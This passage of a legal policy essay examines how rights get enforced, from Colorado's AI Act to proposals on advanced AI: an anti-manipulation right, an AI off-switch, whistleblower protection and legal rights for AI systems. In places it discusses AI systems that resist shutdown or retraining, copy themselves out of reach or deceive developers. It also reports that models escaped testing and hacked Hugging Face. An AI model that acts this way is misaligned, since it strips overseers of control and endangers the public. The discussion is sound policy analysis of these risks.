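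Businesses object to the replacement too. The lenders' trade group AFSA (2026) told the attorney general that a proper human review function is "a complex operational capability" and asked for nine to twelve months without enforcement once the rules are final. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI could also delay the act. In late November, however, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January 2027 as the starting date.

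Cost explains less about which rights became enforceable in Europe. The GDPR was expensive for business and became law anyway, and Britain's competition regulator ordered nine banks to build new systems for open banking. A low cost does not guarantee compliance either. Most companies can cheaply send a customer a spreadsheet of her own data, but most of the services in the portability audits did not fully comply.

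### When breaking the law is cheaper

Whether a company respects a right also depends on the likely penalty for violating it. A company that cares only about money will comply if the chance of a penalty, multiplied by its size, exceeds the cost of complying.

A Colorado lender that refuses a loan and ignores the applicant's request for human review faces a civil penalty of up to $20,000 for each consumer or transaction, according to FindLaw. If a proper review costs $200, a made-up but plausible figure, ignoring the request is cheaper unless the chance of a penalty is more than 1%.

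The threshold is 1% however many requests a lender ignores. Ignoring 1,000 of them saves $200,000 and risks $20 million in penalties, and 1% of $20 million is $200,000. The threshold does depend on the size of the penalty, and courts need not impose the maximum. The maximum was $2,000 before the legislature raised it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protection Act*, and at that level the chance of a penalty would have to exceed 10%. For an elderly victim the maximum is now $50,000, which lowers the threshold to 0.4%.

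The cure period favours lenders. Until 2030, if the attorney general thinks a company can fix a violation, he must send it a notice and wait 60 days before taking it to court. Suppose nine in ten lenders that get a notice fix the problem in time. They avoid the penalty and pay only the $200 that complying would have cost. The average cost of being caught is then 0.1 × $20,000 + 0.9 × $200, or $2,180, so complying is cheaper only if the chance of being caught exceeds about 9%. If every lender could fix the problem in time, waiting for the notice would always be cheaper.

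The act does not guarantee a cure period for knowing or repeated violations, which should stop a lender from doing this openly for years. But the attorney general has to prove that the violation was knowing or repeated. A lender could reply that it believed a $200 review of a $500 loan was not commercially reasonable, and if a court agreed that it wasn't, the lender never owed the review.

The chance of a penalty will probably be low at first. The attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a U.S. Chamber of Commerce submission. Crenshaw complains that this promise isn't binding and asks for a twelve-month delay instead. Even so, an ordinary lender that neglects a few requests probably faces less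 than a 1% chance of a penalty.

Real companies are less calculating than this. Many obey the law because their lawyers tell them to, or because they fear bad publicity. They also overreact to fines, which helps regulators. In a noyb survey of data protection professionals, 67.4% said that a fine against their own company would push its managers towards compliance, and 61.5% said the same of fines against other organisations. The calculation also assumes that the company could pay the penalty, which would not be true for a catastrophe.

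### Harm that people can see, and time

The contrast between delisting and genetic discrimination suggests that people are more likely to use a right if they can tell that something has happened to them. This explanation fits the pattern of use better than most of the others.

Noticing the harm is still not enough if the remedy isn't worth the trouble. Customers know when they can't move their playlists, but an export file that no other service accepts doesn't help them.

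It may be too early to judge the newer rights. Colorado's neural data provisions have been in force for little more than two years and Connecticut's for five months. American privacy law also grew slowly, and an observer in 1905 would have thought it a minor success at best. But time alone does not bring enforcement. Compliance with portability requests hardly changed over three years, and cognitive liberty remains unenforced after more than a quarter of a century. The rule on automated decisions began to matter after the GDPR brought larger fines and drivers' groups began to bring cases, which suggests that its enforcement depended on those changes more than on time.

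### Few cases, chosen because they are known

Twelve rows are too few to separate eight explanations, especially when several tend to occur together. The right to be forgotten had an older law, a single dominant duty-bearer, a cheap remedy and a visible harm, so it is unclear which mattered most. Four of the rows also depend on the same EU law. Apart from Chile and Brazil, the evidence is entirely European and American.

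The choice of cases is a more serious problem. Some of the proposed rights in Jimoh's queue may have failed despite having a precise duty and an obvious duty-bearer. Hindsight is also a problem, because it is easier to describe a right's duty as clear when you already know the right succeeded.

A fairer test would score proposals before their outcomes are known. The neural data bills pending in American states would suit this test, because the Illinois bill would let people sue and most of the others would leave enforcement to officials. Colorado will also provide some data. From January 2028, its attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has brought, how many companies were given time to fix a violation and how many of those failed to fix it. That requirement expires at the start of 2030, when the law stops giving companies that time, so only two reports are guaranteed.

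## Could a new right protect people from advanced AI?

A new right could help protect people from manipulation by AI systems and could protect employees who report dangers. It is a poor way to prevent a catastrophe, because courts mostly act after someone has broken the law, when it may be too late to repair the damage. California, New York and Illinois have instead put duties on the largest AI developers, but none requires a company to get a model approved before releasing it.

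Advanced AI means general-purpose systems at or beyond today's frontier, including possible systems more capable than people. There are four main kinds of proposal for protecting people from it:

- rights for individuals, such as a right not to be manipulated;
- claims that everyone holds together, such as human control over AI;
- a right for employees of AI companies to warn others about dangers;
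- legal rights for AI systems, which two scholars think would make people safer.

### A right not to be manipulated

Yuval Shany, who argued in 2023 for a separate right to a human decision, has since proposed a longer list. Shany (2025), in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, recommends seven rights:

1. access to AI systems;
2. protection of privacy from harmful uses of AI;
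3. freedom from algorithmic bias and unfairness;
4. transparency and explanations;
5. freedom from manipulation by algorithms;
6. human decisions and human interaction;
7. accountability for harm that AI causes.

The White House's 2022 Blueprint covered much of Shany's list, but not access or manipulation. Shany wants to start with a nonbinding text, so his seven rights would not be enforceable even if states adopted it. He prefers this partly because governments might agree to it and partly because he thinks elected bodies should shape any binding version. He also leaves open for now whether the rights would legally bind companies.

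The right against manipulation would cover techniques that bypass people's reasoning by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses, such as software that poses as a human and "dark patterns", which are designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. Freedom of thought already forbids complete control of someone's mind, and Shany wants a right that also covers weaker influence. He accepts that it would need exceptions because some manipulation is trivial or useful, such as nudging people to stop smoking. People also choose some manipulation, as when users treat an AI companion as a real person.

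A companion app might beg users not to leave whenever they try to cancel their subscriptions. The user holds the right and the company owes the duty, but a user who stays can't easily prove that the plea changed his mind. If 600 in every 1,000 users would cancel when the app says nothing, and 450 would cancel when it begs, the plea keeps 150 people. But 400 of the 550 who stay would have stayed anyway, so the chance that the plea swayed any given user who stays is about 27%, which is too low to win most lawsuits.

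A regulator with access to the company's data could show the effect easily. Shany himself thinks that enforcement led by victims is largely ineffective for AI, because the harms are dispersed and hard to see. He suggests having internal or external bodies review companies regularly. The EU already bans some manipulative AI systems, so a new right there would mainly give users a clearer basis for suing.

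This right can still be useful when enforcement is slow. The company uses the same trick on everyone, so a regulator who stops it after a year protects later users.

### Human control as a collective right

In January 2026 a coalition of campaigners met in New Orleans to agree on principles for AI, and the meeting produced the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, lists supporters as different as Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, the American Federation of Teachers and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The institute is a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation. In its polling, 83% of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, but the question was easy to agree with because it didn't mention any trade-offs.

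Some of the 33 principles would require much more. Companies would have to give powerful AI systems an off-switch and could not build systems that copy themselves or resist being shut down. Governments would ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it was safe and "strong public buy-in".

The declaration mostly states duties, but a legislature could turn them into a right to live under human control. Everyone would hold it, as with the right to a healthy environment, and developers would obviously have duties under it. It would be difficult to decide whether a developer had broken the rule, because a judge would have to say how many scientists make a consensus, and whether public buy-in means an opinion poll, a referendum or an act of parliament. A legislature could avoid these questions by banning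 training above a certain amount of computing power without a licence, but then most of the protection would come from the licensing law rather than the right.

Detecting a breach would also be hard, because companies train models in private. Inspectors would need access to large data centres and to the companies' own tests. If only one country enforced the ban, a developer elsewhere could carry on.

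The off-switch is easier to check, at least in part, because an inspector could ask a company to shut down a system and time how long it takes. But the principle requires only that the system's "human operators" can stop it, so the public would depend on the company's willingness to do so. The switch would also fail if the system had already copied itself to computers elsewhere, which is presumably why the declaration also bans designs that allow this.

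### A right to warn

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, mostly OpenAI, published an open letter calling for "a right to warn". They wanted companies to allow staff to criticise them over risks, provide an anonymous way to reach regulators and independent experts, and not punish employees who went public after other channels had failed. Weeks earlier, reporters had revealed that departing OpenAI staff could lose their equity under their exit agreements if they criticised the company. OpenAI said it would not enforce those terms.

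California enacted part of this idea in *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), which mostly regulates AI developers but also gives some of their employees a right that they can enforce themselves. Staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents can report that the company has broken the act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger through a "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve an AI model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

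If the company punishes her for the report, she can sue and ask the court for an immediate order to protect her. Once she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees. The largest developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company and update them every month.

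This right has an identifiable holder and duty-bearer, a fairly definite duty and a remedy. The employee knows when her employer has punished her, though she may have to prove why. She may also learn of a danger months before it hurts anyone, which an outsider rarely can.

The main weakness of the whistleblower protections in California's AI law is how few people they cover. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Luskin (2025) also criticises the rules in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but credits the act with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell staff about their rights.

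An engineer who maintains an AI company's computers might notice that a colleague has switched off the monitoring of a powerful model. The new protection probably does not cover her, because assessing risk is not her job. California's general whistleblower law might cover her, but it protects people who report suspected violations of the law, and a dangerous act may be legal.

SB 53 also protects employees only when they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to act on the report. Its new provisions do not cover an employee who goes to a newspaper, so the act does not create the public right to warn that the 2024 letter asked for. The EU's whistleblower directive does protect people who speak publicly if the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report, or if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. The AI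 Act applies that directive to reports of violations of the Act.

A protected warning helps only if someone acts on it. The attorney general can pass a report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, and can sue the developer for breaking SB 53. The act doesn't give the office power to halt the training of a dangerous model.

### Legal rights for AI systems

One proposal gives rights to the AI systems themselves. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that people would be safer if AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue for damage. They mean future systems that are at least as capable as people and pursue goals their makers did not intend. Their argument does not depend on whether such systems are conscious.

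Under current law, a company owns its AI systems and can turn off or retrain one whose goals differ from the company's. A capable system that expects this has a reason to resist. People who expect it to resist then have a reason to strike first, which gives the system another reason to attack. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

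Salib and Goldstein think a legal right not to be shut down would not solve the problem. Honouring it would burden people and give them little in return, so AI systems would expect them to abandon it. People who thought the systems would become more powerful would also have a reason to break the promise while they still could.

Contracts are different because both sides gain. Salib and Goldstein use a simple sale to show this, scoring how well each party does.

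| What happens | Buyer and seller without contract law | Buyer and seller with contract law |
|---|---|---|
| No sale | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Seller delivers, buyer doesn't pay | 5 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| Buyer pays, seller doesn't deliver | 0 and 5 | 2 and 2 |
| Both keep the bargain | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |

Without contract law, each party does better by cheating, so neither trades and both get 1. If a court makes a cheater pay damages and legal costs, the reward for cheating falls from 5 to 2, so both parties prefer to keep the bargain and get 3.

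An AI system might supply a cure for a cancer in exchange for computing time. Salib and Goldstein think that billions of such deals would eventually make peace worth far more than victory. AI systems with property would also have something to lose, so the law could punish them for violence or fraud. Political rights, such as the vote, are probably unnecessary for this.

The Future of Life Institute's declaration opposes legal personhood for AI and says companies should not design systems that deserve it. Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, Catholic World News reported. Idaho and Utah have passed laws denying AI legal personhood.

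The objection about responsibility is serious. If an AI system with its own bank account hired a drone that injured someone, its developer could argue that the system had acted for itself, and the account might hold only $2,000. Salib and Goldstein point out that companies also make contracts and own property without being human. But people also set up companies to avoid paying their debts, so the comparison partly supports the critics. A legislature could reduce the problem by keeping the developer liable as well.

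It is also unclear who would hold the right. One model can run as thousands of copies at once, and its developer may retrain it next month. A court would have to decide whether the retrained model still owned the old one's property and owed its debts.

The argument is weakest for the most capable and dangerous AI systems, because trade keeps the peace only while people have something valuable to offer. Salib and Goldstein reply that even an AI system better than people at everything might leave less valuable work to them so that it could spend its own time on more valuable work. Trade could then continue, but what people offered might still be worth less than what the system could take by force. Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights are not a panacea.

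### The four proposals compared

| Proposal | Holder | Duty-bearer | How a breach comes to light | Who can stop it | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulation (Shany) | Each user | Companies, if a binding law follows | A regulator inspects company data | Regulator or court | After some users have suffered, but before others do |
| No superintelligence without consent (Future of Life Institute) | Everyone | Developers | Inspectors visit data centres and see test results | Governments, probably acting together | Only before a company loses control of the system |
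| Right to warn (SB 53) | Staff who work on safety risks | Their employer | The employee sees that her employer has punished her | A court | Soon after the punishment, but the danger continues unless someone acts on her report |
| Contract and property rights for AI (Salib and Goldstein) | AI systems | Anyone who trades with them | The injured party complains | A court | After each small breach, but not after a catastrophe |

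### Why a catastrophe is different

Most rights work by making the person who broke the rule repair the damage. A shop can refund the price of a kettle, and a bank can reconsider a loan, but nobody can repair the damage from an engineered pandemic in this way. Salib and Goldstein similarly argue that a peace agreement between people and AI systems would be unenforceable, because if an AI system broke it and won, there would be no one left to sue.

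Courts can also act before harm occurs, but they usually require a claimant who faces a concrete threat. An AI catastrophe could harm anyone, so a claimant may struggle to show such a threat. The Santiago Court of Appeals rejected Guido Girardi's claim about his brain data partly because the dangers were hypothetical, even though he owned the headset that collected the data.

A company also cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. If a company worth $50 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $1 billion. But the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $50 million. A $200 million precaution that removed the risk would be worth five times its price to society, but a company that cared only about money would not buy it.

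Some proposals address part of this problem. The Future of Life Institute's declaration calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. The threat of prison isn't limited by the company's assets, but it deters only people who expect courts to still function after the catastrophe. Shany suggests general compensation funds where the law shields companies that follow best practice from liability. A fund helps survivors but does little to prevent the disaster unless riskier companies contribute more.

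The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages after small accidents that could easily have been much worse. The company responsible would then pay something towards the larger risk while it still had the money. This works only if small accidents happen before a large one and somebody learns of them.

These problems grow with the size of the disaster. An AI-assisted cyberattack that cost $2 billion would meet California's definition of a catastrophe, but the largest technology companies could pay for the damage, and the courts would still be working.

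### Duties to act in advance

Human rights lawyers can answer much of this by pointing out that, under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state must sometimes act before anyone gets hurt. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people who lived beside it. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2004 that Turkey had violated the right to life by failing to prevent the disaster.

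The court extended this reasoning to a diffuse global danger in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, decided on 9 April 2024. An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women argued that their government was doing too little about climate change, which makes dangerous heatwaves more frequent. The judges ruled by 16 votes to one that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life. They held that a state must adopt and apply rules capable of reducing the existing and potentially irreversible effects of climate change. Switzerland had not properly set out how much greenhouse gas it could still emit, and it had missed an earlier emissions target.

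The judges also allowed the association to sue on behalf of people at risk without proving that climate change affected any one of them seriously enough to sue individually. Four women who sued in their own names lost on this point because none could meet that standard.

A similar case about AI might accuse a government of having no rules on systems that could kill thousands of people. Shany takes a compatible view, treating accountability for AI as partly a matter of states' general obligation to ensure human rights, "including by managing the technological ecosystem", and not only of individual claims. The Council of Europe's AI treaty could strengthen such a case.

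A case about AI would probably be harder to win than the Swiss women's case. Their judges relied on strong scientific agreement about climate change and on targets that governments had already accepted, and they tied the special rule for associations to climate cases. AI has no comparable agreement or targets. Salib and Goldstein cite a 2023 survey in which thousands of AI researchers put the odds of losing control of future AI, with human extinction or a similar outcome, at about 19%. That figure is alarming, but it is an estimate of something that has never happened. Nobody can calculate how much computing power is safe in the way that scientists can calculate how much more carbon dioxide would bring warming to 1.5°C.

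The ruling's effects were also modest. The court left Switzerland to choose its own measures. Two months later both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which supervises judgments, asked for more information when it first reviewed the case in March 2025.

The Convention binds the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind is based, and France, where the AI company Mistral is based, but not the United States or China, where most of the leading developers are. A ruling could still push European governments to regulate foreign models sold in their countries, but not models that a company in California uses only internally.

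### Laws for AI developers

Three American states have imposed duties on AI developers without giving the public rights. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

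| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, 2026 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the safety framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Protection for employees | Staff who work on safety risks | None in the act | Staff who work on safety risks |
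| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who can sue over the safety duties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

Each law requires developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, but none sets a minimum level of safety. A developer that releases a new model without outside testing, for example, breaks the law only if it had promised that testing. This gives developers a reason to promise less, although they must publicly explain any significant change to their frameworks.

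*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control. Anyone can notice that a document is missing, but only the attorney general can sue over it, and a $1 million penalty is less than one day's revenue for even the smallest developer the law covers.

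Under SB 53, California's first AI safety law, regulators cannot order a developer to delay a release. The state's emergency office receives incident reports and regular summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, and the attorney general can seek a penalty. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The hack was the law's first serious test, but it fell outside the law's definitions. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply.

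The definition of a critical safety incident helps explain why. It covers stolen model weights or loss of control only if someone is hurt or killed. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, unless the developer was testing for that. A break-in to another company's computers that injures no one can easily fall outside the definition.

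Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, in 2024. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that settling for the narrower law was a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

New York's law became weaker before it was finalized. The original bill prohibited releasing a model that could create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. It also barred developers from firing employees who flagged risks, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's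 law. That version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, omits both the release ban and the employee protection, and it expressly denies people the right to sue over violations.

The act does give New York a specialist regulator. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office, within the state's financial services department, that can write further rules on reporting. Developers pay its running costs, so it should not have to rely on a budget as small as the one Colorado gave its attorney general. The office can also fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to register. Registration requires details such as the company's owners and contacts, but not proof that its models are safe.

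Illinois has gone furthest in checking what developers claim. Governor JB Pritzker signed its act on 6 July 2026 and said Congress and the president should already have passed something similar (Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see the unredacted documents and must report any significant departure from the rules. The developer publishes the report with redactions.

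Of the measures in the three laws, the audit best addresses the problem of detection, because it doesn't depend on an accident or a complaint. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, who might want to be hired again the next year. The auditor also checks whether the developer has complied with the act's transparency and framework rules, not whether its models are safe enough to release.

Illinois gives employees protection similar to California's. Developers may not stop covered employees from disclosing violations or punish them for it, and large developers must provide an anonymous way to report internally (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois defines a covered employee as California does, so its law would probably exclude the same engineer. These rules start in 2027, a year before the audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier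 AI Safety Law*, 2026).

### What a right could add

A general right to be safe from AI would add little to these laws. A judge would have to decide whether a model was too dangerous, usually with much less information than its developer and perhaps in a case that took years. A regulator with its own experts and the power to refuse a licence could decide before the model was released. None of the three states has given a regulator that power, and a right alone would not provide the experts.

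A narrower right could help enforce existing duties. California could let groups such as the Midas Project ask a court to order a developer to publish a missing risk assessment. The judge would only have to check whether the company had published the document it promised. Like the Swiss association, the group would not need to prove a personal loss. Developers would object that competitors and opponents of AI could use such cases to harass them. The legislature could limit that risk by allowing orders to publish but not damages, which would leave lawyers little reason to bring weak cases.

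Legislators could also widen the right to warn, which would place little burden on companies that don't punish their staff. It could cover every employee and contractor, and any serious danger, even a legal one. Protecting people who go to the press is harder, because a warning that a model can help design a weapon might also reveal how to use the model for that. The EU's approach is a reasonable compromise because it normally expects people to try the authorities first, with an exception for emergencies. Under a similar rule, an employee who told the attorney general about a dangerous model and heard nothing as its release date approached could tell the public without losing legal protection.
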